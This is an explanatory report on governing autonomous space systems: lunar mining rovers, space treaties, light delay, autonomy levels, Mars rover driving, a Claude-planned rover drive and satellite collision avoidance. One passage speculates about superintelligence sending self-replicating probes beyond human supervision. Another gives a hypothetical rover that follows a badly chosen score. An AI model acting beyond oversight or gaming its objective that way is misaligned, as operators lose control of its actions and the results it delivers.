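# Governing Autonomous AI Systems in Space: Resources, Human Interests and Settlement

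## What governing autonomous systems in space involves

Governing autonomous systems in space means setting rules for what machines may do beyond Earth without a person's prior approval, who is responsible for the results, and who benefits from them. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions based on what it senses, without a human approving each one. Rovers on Mars and satellites in Earth orbit already work this way part of the time, and several companies want to send such machines to the Moon to dig.

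One of these companies is Starpath, a start-up in Hawthorne, California. According to *Starpath Raises $12M For Lunar Ice Mining*, an article in the space-industry publication Payload, the company plans a solar tower the size of a basketball court, a fleet of rovers that collect icy soil within a 20 km radius, and a processing plant. The plant would melt the ice, split the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and liquefy the oxygen. Starpath hopes to sell the liquid oxygen, which rockets need to burn their fuel, to firms such as SpaceX and Blue Origin.

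Starpath has built the rover, which is still on Earth. Bullard reports in *Lunar Challenge Winner Tests Technology in NASA Thermal Vacuum Chamber* that the company's engineers spent about three days in August 2025 running it in a chamber in Alabama, over a concrete slab topped with rocky terrain. Staff can vary the chamber's vacuum, temperature, humidity and pressure, but they cannot reproduce the Moon's gravity, which is one-sixth of Earth's. This matters because the rover's weight affects how well it can press its digging drum into hard ground.

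No one knows exactly where the ice is, either. Starpath's chief executive, Saurav Shroff, told Payload that his robot must be able to mine thousands or even hundreds of thousands of separate sites, because the company cannot tell beforehand which ones hold water. Two government rovers may narrow that down. NASA has finished building VIPER, which it plans to land near the south pole in 2027 and drive more than 30 km, according to its progress update on its Moon Base rovers. Japan's space agency has shown a test model of the other rover, which is meant to find out how much water the pole has (Kardoudi, 2026, *Japan shows the tank-legged rover that will hunt Moon ice for fuel*).

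Suppose Starpath's fleet arrives and works, but a rover finds dry soil at its assigned patch. A person or a program has to pick where it goes next. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a driver in California could approve each move. NASA intends to have operators on Earth drive its first crew rovers before any astronaut boards them. But a company running a whole fleet has a commercial reason to leave the choice to the software, so on the Moon the choice between human and software control is mostly about cost. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and this light delay makes driving by hand impractical.

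Suppose the rover drives off and throws dust over another country's instruments, damaging them. Starpath did not order it to go there, and the programmers who wrote its route planner did not know about the instruments. Under treaty law, that country would bring its claim for the damage against a launching state, meaning a state that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. That state's own law then determines how much of the cost the company bears.

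No state may claim sovereignty over the Moon, a rule that lawyers call non-appropriation, but whether a company owns the ice it digs up there is disputed. A miner may be able to keep others out even without owning the land, because the good sites are small. In September 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, said that China's Chang'e-7 probe had been heading for the exact site near Shackleton crater that interests the United States, and that its rover and hopping unit could have blocked access to the best ground. *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t a Hold legértékesebb* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Qubit, carries his remarks and adds that China had just postponed the launch to 2027. Isaacman runs the rival programme and has reasons to emphasise the competition, but the geography supports his concern, since both countries want bases in polar areas of only a few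 square kilometres.

People other than the buyer and seller of the oxygen also have interests at stake. Most countries have no rover, and the people who may want the same ice in a hundred years cannot take part in the contract. The hardest of the four questions to turn into a rule is whether anyone represents these outsiders and whether their interests affect what the rover does.

### Principals, agents and kinds of machine

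Economists call the party that acts the agent and the party it acts for the principal. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to serve a principal who cannot fully observe or control it. Starpath's rover would be an agent of Starpath, and Starpath an agent of its investors. Calling a machine an agent means only that someone has given it a task and cannot watch every step, not that it is a legal person or has intentions. If, hypothetically, Starpath's engineers scored the rover on tonnes of soil per battery charge, it would favour loose, dry ground and bring back very little ice, even while working as designed.

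Automation is older and simpler than autonomy. An automated machine carries out steps that its designers fixed in advance, such as opening a valve when a tank reaches a set pressure. Payload describes Starpath's processing plant as "autonomous", though ordinary industrial automation might well be enough to do the melting, splitting and liquefying in the right order. The rover that picks its own digging site is autonomous in the stricter sense. Autonomy depends on acting without approval rather than on capability, so a crude program can be autonomous when a very capable one that only suggests routes to a human driver is not.

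A general-purpose AI is a single system, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its developers never separately designed it to do. Starpath's plan does not obviously need one. Whether a machine uses general-purpose AI matters to whoever has to approve it, because engineers can list and test each thing a mining rover is able to do (drive, dig, dump, wait), but nobody can write such a list for a system that plans, writes code and gives instructions to other machines.

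The risk also depends on whether the AI operates the spacecraft or only runs on a computer in orbit. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, treats space-based data centres and autonomous satellite operations as separate topics, and regulators would do well to do the same. A data centre in orbit could use a language model to answer customers' questions while conventional software keeps the satellite on course. A bad answer from that model would do about as much harm as one from a server on the ground, but if the model also controlled the thrusters, a bad answer could cause a collision.

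Some satellites fall in between. Operators increasingly use on-board programs to filter and rank a satellite's observations before sending them down. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026) presents this as a way to save bandwidth. Such a program doesn't steer the satellite, but it determines which pictures of a flood or a troop movement people on the ground will see. The Emirati company Orbitworks launched the first of ten planned "AI-enabled" Earth observation satellites in October 2026, according to *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. The label "AI-enabled" could mean that the AI reads images, points the camera or flies the satellite, and these call for different rules.

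### The treaties and the committee

Five United Nations treaties form the core of the space law in force. The Outer Space Treaty sets the basic rules: every country may explore and use space, no state may appropriate it, and no state may deploy weapons of mass destruction there. It has been in force since October 1967, according to *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020), from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). The Rescue Agreement of 1968 requires states to help astronauts in distress. The Liability Convention of 1972 sets the standards of liability for damage that space objects cause. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires states to register with the UN whatever they launch. The Moon Agreement of 1979 expands on the Outer Space Treaty's provisions for the Moon and other celestial bodies, and binds only the small number of states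 that have ratified it. These descriptions follow UNOOSA's summary, *Treaties*.

None of the five treaties mentions artificial intelligence, and people who work with them disagree about how much that matters. China's government says in *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (Xinhua, 2026) that the legal regime is "increasingly lagging behind" what states and companies do in space. Rosanna Hoffmann, a UNOOSA legal officer quoted in the UN's *International Space Law Explained*, rejects the idea that the treaties are outdated. The space-governance scholar Cassandra Steer (2026) offers a way to reconcile these views. She reads the Outer Space Treaty as a constitution, whose lasting principles need to be supplemented by detailed rules that can change. On her reading, the principles have held up well enough, but an operator like Starpath lacks the detailed rules, such as one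 on how close one robot may dig to another.

COPUOS, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, would normally write that layer. States founded it in 1958 and made it permanent in 1959, and all five treaties came out of it, according to Austria in Space's *International Space Law*. It has a scientific and technical subcommittee and a legal subcommittee. A proposal usually begins with a working group or expert group under one of them, which drafts text and meets between sessions. The draft then goes to the subcommittee and on to the full Committee. A treaty must then go to the UN General Assembly for adoption and to individual states for ratification. Guidelines are quicker because states don't have to ratify them, but they aren't legally binding.

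The Committee makes decisions at every stage by consensus, which Martinez (2026) describes in *COPUOS at a turning point* as "100 percent agreement". Any one of COPUOS's 110 member states can therefore block a text. Martinez, who writes for the Secure World Foundation, a permanent observer at the Committee, reports that this happened at the June 2026 session. The United States had earlier rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations". China and several others wanted to keep the old term, and delegates tried various substitutes but could not agree on one. The session ended without an agreed report, and therefore without an agreed agenda or schedule of work for 2027.

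Progress is just as slow on matters where almost everyone wants the same thing. In 2019 COPUOS adopted guidelines under which satellite operators should exchange contact details and check for possible collisions. Six years later it set up an expert group to work out how to apply them. The group has heard from 96 experts in 40 countries and has a mandate until 2028. In June 2026 its members could not agree on draft recommendations. In November, according to WAM, they were still drafting two, one on round-the-clock contact points for operators and one on sharing orbital data. Agreeing on contact points is easier than agreeing on what an autonomous mining fleet may do near a rival's base.

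The Committee has produced no treaties since 1979. Consensus alone cannot explain this, because the Committee also worked by consensus when it produced five treaties between 1967 and 1979. Its membership has since grown much larger and wants more varied things from space. Martinez also points to hostility among the major powers and a UN cash shortage that cut the 2026 session from eight days to seven and limited most speeches to three minutes. When members do agree, he writes, they have often had to weaken the substance to reach agreement.

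Members still want to keep the consensus rule, and they have a case. It lets a small state block a text, which that state could not do alone under majority voting, and a major power is unlikely to obey a rule that others passed over its objection. As alternatives, Steer points to smaller groupings of like-minded states and to non-binding principles such as the Artemis Accords, a set of guidelines for activity on the Moon. These can move faster because fewer parties have to agree, but for the same reason the parties most likely to collide with one another may not both take part.

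### Three time scales

Claims about autonomous systems in space mix what is happening now, what companies plan, and what philosophers and forecasters think is possible. These three need to be separated because a rule for each has a different kind of support.

Autonomous systems already used in space have flight records, so investigators can study what the machines did and where they failed, and regulators can argue from cases. Wang cites the automated collision avoidance of Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, and the self-driving of NASA's Mars rovers as autonomy already in service. Starlink accounts for about two-thirds of the roughly 15,000 satellites in orbit, by Brookings' count. The Ingenuity helicopter made 72 flights on Mars. These records cannot establish Wang's claim that the move into space is humanity's "next inevitable leap".

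Industry on the Moon and asteroids so far consists of prototypes, contracts and announcements. According to NASA's *Lunar Resource-Seeking Technologies*, the agency is paying Interlune, a Seattle company, $6.9 million over a year and a half for a device that collects lunar soil, then extracts and measures the gases in it. This is prospecting, which is still far from production. Interlune (2026) reports nearly $500 million in binding purchase agreements for helium-3, a rare gas that it plans to harvest first, compared with $23 million in venture capital. It also promises a mission-ready tool for preparing lunar ground by 2028. The purchase agreements are good evidence of demand for helium-3, but not of anyone's ability to deliver it.

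Company and agency accounts need careful reading. NASA's rover update describes MAPP, a small prospecting rover from the firm Lunar Outpost, as having "operated at the Moon's South Pole" in 2025. Space.com's *Lunar Outpost has big plans for the moon* reports that the lander tipped over on arrival and the rover never got to explore. Qubit puts the landing site 160 km from the pole and notes that no probe has yet made a soft landing at the pole itself. Lunar Outpost still expects an "autonomous robotic workforce" to build the Moon base. It may be right. People are building the hardware, but there is very little evidence so far about how much the machines will dig, at what cost or by when. Asteroid mining is further off still. The UAE's asteroid mission, due to launch in 2028, is for exploration rather than mining.

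The remaining time scale involves expansion using AI far more capable than any that exists. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them. Some writers expect a superintelligence to send out self-replicating probes, hypothetical spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material, and to settle regions that no human could supervise. For Starpath, space resources means ice, but on this time scale the term also includes sunlight and whole star systems. These writers also worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Some hope that settlement would reduce this risk, and some fear that the AI doing the settling would be a source of it.

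All of this rests on an argument that usually runs roughly as follows: someone builds a superintelligence, machines learn to copy themselves from raw rock, the copies can travel between stars, and whoever arrives first keeps what they take. Physics is relevant to some of these steps and current AI research to others, but nobody has observed any of them. People also tend to overestimate how likely a long chain of steps is. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones held, all four together would have about a 24 percent chance. The subject still matters if the probability is low, because nobody can recall a probe that is light years away, so any rule for it would have to exist before launch. It is just as reasonable to worry that people who write rules this far ahead, for machines that no one can yet describe, will probably get the machines wrong.

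## Deciding which choices the machine makes alone

Approving autonomy for a whole rover makes little sense, because its choices put very different things at risk and software can safely make only some of them. Starpath's rover would choose a route, control how hard its drum presses into the soil, stop when a motor overheats, pick its next site, and perhaps decide whether to dig near another country's instruments.

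A workable procedure is to consider each choice separately. This is a proposal, not a rule in force, although engineers already follow parts of it.

1. List every decision the machine will face, including when to stop and do nothing.
2. For each decision, compare the time available before delay causes damage with the time a human answer takes.
3. Ask whether anyone could reverse a wrong choice, and at what cost.
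4. Ask who else, besides the operator, a wrong choice could harm.

When errors are easy to reverse and affect only the operator, the machine can decide alone, even if there is plenty of time to ask. For example, the rover can pick its next patch inside Starpath's own work area, since a bad pick only wastes some battery charge. When an error would be permanent or would harm someone else, and a person can answer in time, the machine should wait. The rover should therefore wait for an answer before digging beside another country's instruments, because it doesn't need to start within the hour and nobody is there to clean a dusty sensor.

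The hard cases are those where an error would be serious and no human can answer in time. People have to make these choices beforehand by setting limits, such as a maximum slope, a zone the rover may not enter, or a condition under which it must stop. Stopping is a good default for a rover, which can usually sit on firm ground for days, but a satellite in low orbit moves at more than 7 km per second and cannot stop. If no limit reduces the risk enough, the operator should not send the machine into that situation.

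### How long a human answer takes

Light delay sets the minimum that a machine must decide alone. The figures below are calculated from distance and the speed of light, and those for the planets vary as the planets orbit the Sun.

| Destination | One way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.3 seconds | about 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | about 3 to 22 minutes | about 6 to 44 minutes |
| Jupiter | about 33 to 54 minutes | about 66 to 108 minutes |
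| Nearest star (Proxima Centauri) | about 4.25 years | about 8.5 years |

Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, has a top wheel speed of 4.2 cm per second, according to *Mobility*, a web page of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover. If Mars is 20 light-minutes away and the rover sends a picture of the ground ahead while it keeps driving, even an instant reply would arrive 40 minutes after the picture was sent. In that time the rover would cover about 100 metres at top speed, or about 62 metres at the 93 or so metres per hour it averages when it steers itself. At either speed, a warning about a rock 30 metres ahead would come too late.

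The rover could instead stop and wait for instructions. If it did so every 10 metres, a 400-metre drive would involve 40 waits of 40 minutes each, or almost 27 hours in total. In June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in a single Martian day and steered itself for 403 of them.

A machine in space often waits much longer for instructions than the light delay, because it needs radio contact with its operators and they need time to think. NASA's proposed Endurance rover, for example, would cover 2,000 km of the Moon's surface in four years, which would require driving at about 1 km per hour. The *Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report* (2025) concludes that drivers on Earth could not keep up that pace, partly because few relay satellites would be available. Endurance would therefore need less frequent oversight than today's Mars rovers, even though its signals would take less than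 two seconds to arrive. For near-Earth asteroids, *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a delay of 10 seconds to about 20 minutes, depending on the orbit. A mining robot there might therefore need different permissions in different months.

### Levels of autonomy

European space agencies and companies share a set of engineering standards under the European Cooperation for Space Standardization. The current standard on operating spacecraft distinguishes four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission (ECSS, 2025).

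| Level | What happens on board |
|---|---|
| E1 | People control the spacecraft in real time; it stores some commands for safety. |
| E2 | The spacecraft runs a schedule of commands that people wrote in advance. |
| E3 | The spacecraft adapts to events, using procedures stored on board. |
| E4 | The spacecraft works towards goals and re-plans the mission to reach them. |

These levels describe what the software can do but don't specify what it may do without approval. An E4 spacecraft could re-plan its whole week and then wait for a person to approve the plan. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) proposes a scale based on permission instead. At its Level 3, a spacecraft may handle its own faults without approval but must submit mission-level plans to the ground. At Level 4, it carries out those plans and reports afterwards, and at Level 5, it reports only on request.

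A permission scale suits the person writing the rules better, but the machine should still have to report its actions however much freedom it has. The less often people approve a choice beforehand, the more they depend on records to find out what went wrong. ECSS requires a spacecraft's on-board software, at every level of autonomy, to report every action that changes the spacecraft's configuration or needs a response from the ground.

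ECSS also requires that people on the ground be able to switch each autonomous function on or off separately. In normal operation, a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again. This control is valuable but too slow for emergencies on Mars, where the command may take 22 minutes to arrive. When the Sun passes between Earth and Mars, it blocks the radio link and no command can arrive. For deep-space missions, ECSS suggests that a spacecraft should normally be able to operate alone for the longest such blackout plus ten days. A standard of this kind is not law and binds a builder only when a customer or regulator insists on it.

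Goal-directed control is older than the current interest in AI. In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run its Deep Space 1 probe. Controllers gave it goals, and it made a plan, carried it out and diagnosed simulated faults. During the trial, it failed to shut off the probe's engine on schedule because two parts of the software were each waiting for the other. Ground tests had not exposed this timing error. The team stopped the experiment, found the cause from the data, and completed the remaining goals a few days later.

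### What Mars rovers choose for themselves

Perseverance builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images, compares possible paths, and avoids both the hazards it detects and any "keep-out zones" that people on Earth have drawn. It also compares successive images to measure how far it has actually moved, a technique called visual odometry, which reveals when the wheels are slipping. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had driven more than 42 km by December 2025. In 14 years, the earlier rover Opportunity drove at most 2.4 km with comparable on-board terrain checks.

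How much of this driving was autonomous depends on the definition. Maimone and colleagues put it at over 90 percent, but by their own breakdown, the rover covered only 75 percent of the distance in the mode that steers around obstacles, and 23 percent following a path from Earth without acting on its own terrain analysis. They do not explain the difference, but the higher figure may include stretches where the rover assessed the ground after people had chosen the path. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) used such a measure in reporting that the software "evaluated" 88 percent of the first 17.7 km. Anyone who sets a rule by percentage of autonomous driving would have to specify the measure.

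The rover also picks some of its scientific targets. A program called AEGIS uses wide-angle pictures to choose rocks for the SuperCam instrument, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. PIXL, an X-ray instrument on the rover's arm, adjusts its measurements to the composition it finds as it scans a rock. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) reports that it had done this over more than 951 Martian days and 52 scans. These choices are easy to hand over because a dull target wastes some time and power, but people can usually order another scan the next day.

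In December 2025 JPL tried using a generative AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to plan two rover drives. Claude ran on Earth rather than on the rover. Engineers gave it background from years of driving experience, along with orbital images and slope data. It marked out a route in ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

People and conventional software then checked the result. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a software copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 variables before sending anything, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). JPL presents the route as made without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the human drivers changed it in places. Ground-level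 pictures that the model had not received gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, with its ordinary software still looking for obstacles between the waypoints.

This was a sensible way to divide the work, because there were hours to check the plan and a mistake could have been permanent. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, which is plausible, though the company has an interest in saying so. Two drives are too few to establish how often the model would fail, since a planner that failed on one drive in three would still have a 44 percent chance of completing two in a row.

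General-purpose AI agents on Earth can now write, run and correct software for hours without help. This does not show that they would be reliable in space, where the soil and ageing hardware may be unlike anything in their training and nobody can fix a mistake in person.

### Satellites that move without asking

Satellites in Earth orbit are close enough for people to control directly, but they pass near other objects too often for people to judge each pass. For every pass, software calculates the probability of a collision from the two objects' predicted paths, their sizes and the uncertainty in their positions. The operator sets a threshold, and the satellite moves if the probability exceeds it.

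SpaceX (2026), in a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, gives the industry's usual threshold as 1 in 10,000 and its own as 3 in 10 million, which is over 300 times stricter. The difference is important because small risks add up. Suppose an operator ignores 10,000 encounters a year, with an average collision risk of 1 in 100,000. All of them could fall below the usual threshold, but together they would lead to 0.1 expected collisions a year, or about one a decade. If the operator ignored the same number under SpaceX's threshold, the expected total would be at most 0.003 a year.

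The stricter threshold requires many more manoeuvres, which use fuel. Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026), Pultarova counts more than 355,000 in twelve months, over three times the number in 2024. Some of that growth is due to SpaceX lowering its threshold in 2025, not to crowding. De Selding noted at the time, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, that this change makes the periods hard to compare.

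Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, expects a collision involving a working Starlink satellite despite all these manoeuvres. He told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a risk of about one in a million, so a million manoeuvres leave the whole constellation with a risk that nobody can remove. His figure cannot be right for every manoeuvre, because SpaceX's satellites manoeuvre when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million, which is already below one in a million. His reasoning still holds with a smaller figure, since a million manoeuvres that each left a risk of 1 in 10 million would add up to 0.1 expected collisions.

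The collision probabilities may be inaccurate, and a strict threshold doesn't correct them. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, calls them highly inaccurate because space weather keeps changing the drag of the upper atmosphere. He thinks satellites often waste fuel "dodging ghosts". Very uncertain tracking can cause the opposite error, because it spreads an object's possible positions over a larger volume, which can make a dangerous pass look improbable.

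Even with good data, two systems can each act sensibly and still conflict. For example, two satellites may be due to cross at the same altitude, with the software on each assuming that the other will hold its course. If both climb 300 metres to avoid a collision, they will still cross at the same altitude.

In September 2019 a Starlink satellite came close to Aeolus, a wind-measuring satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA). In late August, when the estimated risk was about 1 in 50,000, SpaceX saw no need to move. Later tracking data raised the estimate above 1 in 1,000, but a fault in SpaceX's paging system kept its operator from seeing the messages about the increase. ESA staff moved Aeolus, and the satellites passed safely. Each side's first decision was reasonable, since the early estimate was below the usual threshold and ESA acted once it was not. But ESA had to move without knowing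 whether Starlink would move too. An automatic system on the other satellite, reacting to the same new data without announcing its plan, could have undone the manoeuvre. (Who would be legally at fault after such a collision is a separate matter.)

The operators needed an agreement about which satellite moves, and better calculations on either satellite would not have solved this. SpaceX now has such agreements with some operators whose satellites pass through its orbits. The passing satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision well in advance, and the Starlink satellite takes over as the encounter approaches. When there is no agreement, the Starlink satellite moves. SpaceX reports that, in those cases, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in six months.

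That arrangement works as long as only one large constellation behaves this way. China's Thousand Sails constellation will probably occupy some of the same regions, and if its satellites also always move, the problem of the two climbing satellites returns. Operators could avoid it by publishing planned moves early and agreeing on who gives way. SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often don't share their satellites' predicted paths or contact details. SpaceX competes with some of these operators, but ESA's trouble reaching SpaceX in 2019 shows that it is dangerous when operators can't contact each other. Lewis would rather keep the constellations at separate altitudes, which would remove most of these encounters but give the first operator to arrive a claim on the best altitudes.

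### How these systems fail, and how people find out

A rover can fail on unfamiliar ground even when its software works as intended. Perseverance's maps show the shape of the terrain, but shape alone does not reveal wheel slip or soft soil. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes to reduce this weakness with software that learns from experience. During the climb out of Jezero Crater, planners expected one slope to be easy because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser, and several drives ended early. Visual odometry revealed the problem by showing that the rover was moving less than its wheels were turning. At another site, the slip exceeded 94 percent, and the scientists gave up on the rocks they had wanted to reach.

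The detector can fail as well. Visual odometry needs visible features to track, and in late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so bland that the software repeatedly found none. Maimone and colleagues report that the technique has worked 99.83 percent of the time over the mission, but that this short stretch produced 42 percent of all its failures. A high average success rate can therefore hide repeated failures in one kind of place. The software detected and reported each failure. The planners then switched off the usual protection for one drive and required a successful check only every 20 metres, because they had found the ground firm and the rover is designed to be able to free itself after that much wheel motion without progress.

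Radiation and age damage electronics in subtler ways. Perseverance carries a fast commercial processor that was originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor's memory has no protection against radiation. Engineers have begun using this processor to locate the rover by matching its pictures against orbital maps. Repeated runs on identical data gave slightly different answers, less than a millimetre apart, and a memory test then found at least 46 unreliable bits among the 2 gigabytes. The new software avoids those parts of the memory, runs the calculation more than once, and accepts a position only if two answers agree, nominally to within 10 cm. In February 2026 one run failed an internal check, the next two agreed, and the rover used the result.

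Repetition catches random faults like these but not design errors, which give the same wrong answer every time. ECSS therefore requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors. It also forbids a monitoring function from reacting to a single reading, since one false value could otherwise shut down a healthy spacecraft.

People on Earth can introduce faults too. Perseverance's engineers changed some settings to prevent abrupt braking, and the steering motors then began to stop with high-current faults on easy ground. The engineers used the motor readings to find the cause and adjusted the settings again.

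Engineers rely on telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends home, to work out why it made a decision. When the radio link is slow, designers may have the spacecraft send only the result of a decision and leave out the data behind it. Engineers then learn that a rover turned left but not what it identified as an obstacle. ECSS requires each anomaly report to include the time and a record of the input data, and requires that people on the ground can retrieve any value that an autonomous function uses. It is best to find gaps in the telemetry before launch. Testers can give engineers only the data that the spacecraft would send and ask them to reconstruct a decision that went wrong. In orbit, the missing data is often about another operator's satellite. SpaceX detects some bad predictions because they are physically absurd, such as a path that falls back to Earth for a satellite in a stable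 orbit. Others are discovered only when the satellite is not where it was predicted to be.

### Mining robots as of 2026

Starpath's rover would have to dig soil in bulk, which no robot has yet done beyond Earth. Rovers on the Moon and Mars have carried instruments and taken small samples. Li and colleagues list NASA's IPEx, a robot meant to excavate and haul lunar soil in quantity, among the machines for 2026 to 2030. They say current space robots still depend heavily on operators on the ground. They also use "autonomous" loosely, calling the Soviet Lunokhod 1 of 1970 the first autonomous rover although a crew on Earth steered it by television.

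Mines on Earth already use fleets of self-driving trucks and drills, but digging is harder to automate than driving, particularly in low gravity, where a rover has little weight to hold it against the soil. NASA's RASSOR test excavators make up for this with drums that turn in opposite directions, so that the forces largely cancel. The software must also estimate how hard and sticky the material is while the tool is changing it. According to Li and colleagues, robots detect obstacles fairly well, but people on Earth still interpret most of the geology. Robots send back radar and spectral data and wait while specialists decide where to dig.

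Li and colleagues propose combining large AI models with a library of tested skills and a separate program that checks each plan against the physics of the robot. The robot would hold back when it was too uncertain. They describe a research programme rather than working machines, and it will be hard to test because other test sites on Earth share the limits of the chamber that Starpath used, and simulators are weakest at modelling how tools and soil interact.

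For a first lunar mine, the evidence supports letting a rover drive inside a marked area, avoid obstacles, and stop when its motors or wheels behave unexpectedly, but not yet letting it choose alone how to dig in unfamiliar ground. On the Moon, a person can look at the first cut and answer within minutes when a relay is available, and the operator can widen the rover's permissions as its digging record grows. On an asteroid 20 light-minutes away, the operator would have to choose between mining very slowly and leaving digging decisions to a machine with a much shorter record.

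## Authorising the system and assigning liability for harm

A state must authorise a rover's flight before the operator can widen the rover's permissions. A company obtains a licence from its government, a state registers the machine after launch, and the government supervises what the machine does. If the machine causes damage, the victim's government can bring a claim. The treaties in force apply these steps to any space object, whether a person or a program controls it, so licensing and registration are fairly easy to extend to autonomous systems. Supervision and claims are harder to extend because both often depend on knowing why the machine acted as it did.

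The main rules are in three articles of the Outer Space Treaty, which the United Nations (2002) reprints in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*. Under Article VI, states are responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and the "appropriate" state must give each company "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VII, launching states are liable for damage their objects cause to other states and their people. Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

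One state can be responsible for making sure its company obeys the treaty while another is liable to pay for damage. If Starpath launched its rover from New Zealand, the United States would have to supervise the company, but New Zealand, as a launching state, could owe compensation. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Article VII does not explicitly require fault or refer to Article VI. The Liability Convention later added rules on fault.

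### Licence and registration

Each state designs its own licences. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reviews what the rocket carries, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio. Neither has a clear mandate over how a robot digs on the Moon. An executive order of August 2025 required the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising such new activities.

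Since a satellite is useless without a radio link, the FCC can attach conditions that have little to do with radio. On 25 November 2026 it approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres. According to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX must have its first satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040, or lose the authorisation. The FCC accepted the company's debris plan for orbits below 600 km. To use higher orbits, SpaceX must apply again with a final plan.

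Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's request. Objections centred on collisions, satellites that fail before disposal, and the danger to people on the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX's promises included testing each satellite at a low altitude before raising it.

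The FCC had already licensed Starlink in stages. It allowed 7,500 more second-generation satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred its decision on the rest. A regulator could approve autonomy the same way, letting new avoidance software control a hundred satellites first and more after a review. This is only a proposal, and the Starmind conditions reported in the press concern numbers, dates and debris, not how the software makes decisions.

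After launch, a launching state must enter the object in its own registry and send the details to the UN. If there are several launching states, they choose which of them will register it. The Registration Convention requires the names of the launching states, a designator, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". States must send these details "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. A victim can use the record to find out which government to address, but the record need not include the operator's contact details or indicate that the satellite steers itself.

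States could add both without amending the treaty, because the Convention lets them send the UN additional information at any time. But someone would have to keep that information current, and Martinez reports that budget cuts have left the UN's space office struggling to do this even for the existing registration data.

### Supervising decisions that nobody approved

The Outer Space Treaty does not define "continuing supervision", but the term cannot sensibly mean that an official watches every decision. Using the recent rate for second-generation Starlink satellites, 46 avoidance manoeuvres each per year, a million satellites would make about three manoeuvres every two seconds. Even an operator on Earth may learn of a decision made on Mars 22 minutes late.

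A more workable reading of "continuing supervision" is that the state must remain able to limit, examine and change what its companies' machines do. Governments supervise airlines this way without approving each turn of the aircraft. The word "continuing" suggests that the state must do more than issue a licence. SpaceX's reports to the FCC on its avoidance manoeuvres are an example of supervision after the fact, although manoeuvre totals reveal little about any one decision.

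A licence for an autonomous system could set limits that a simple, separately tested program enforces. It could also require the operator to report promptly whenever the system affects another operator's property, and let the regulator order the operator to switch off a particular function. Retraining is harder to regulate. If an operator updates a learned model every week, the regulator may soon be supervising software it never examined, but requiring approval for every version would delay safety fixes. As a compromise, the operator could run each version on the same few thousand recorded encounters and seek approval only if the decisions change by more than an agreed amount.

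The law firm Taylor Wessing doubts that a state can meaningfully supervise an AI whose reasoning is opaque even to its creators. This is a good objection if supervision means reading the model's reasons, but a weaker one if it means enforcing limits on behaviour. A regulator doesn't need to understand a rover's neural network to check that the rover stayed out of a forbidden zone. But if a single decision could do permanent harm, checking afterwards would be too late, and the state would have to supervise the system before launch.

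### How a claim works

The Liability Convention sets different rules for damage on Earth and in space. If a space object causes damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, so the victim need not prove fault. The launching state can reduce or avoid payment only by showing gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side, and it loses this defence if its own activity broke international law. If a space object damages another state's space object anywhere else, or people or property on board, the launching state is liable only if the damage was due to its fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". The Convention does not define fault.

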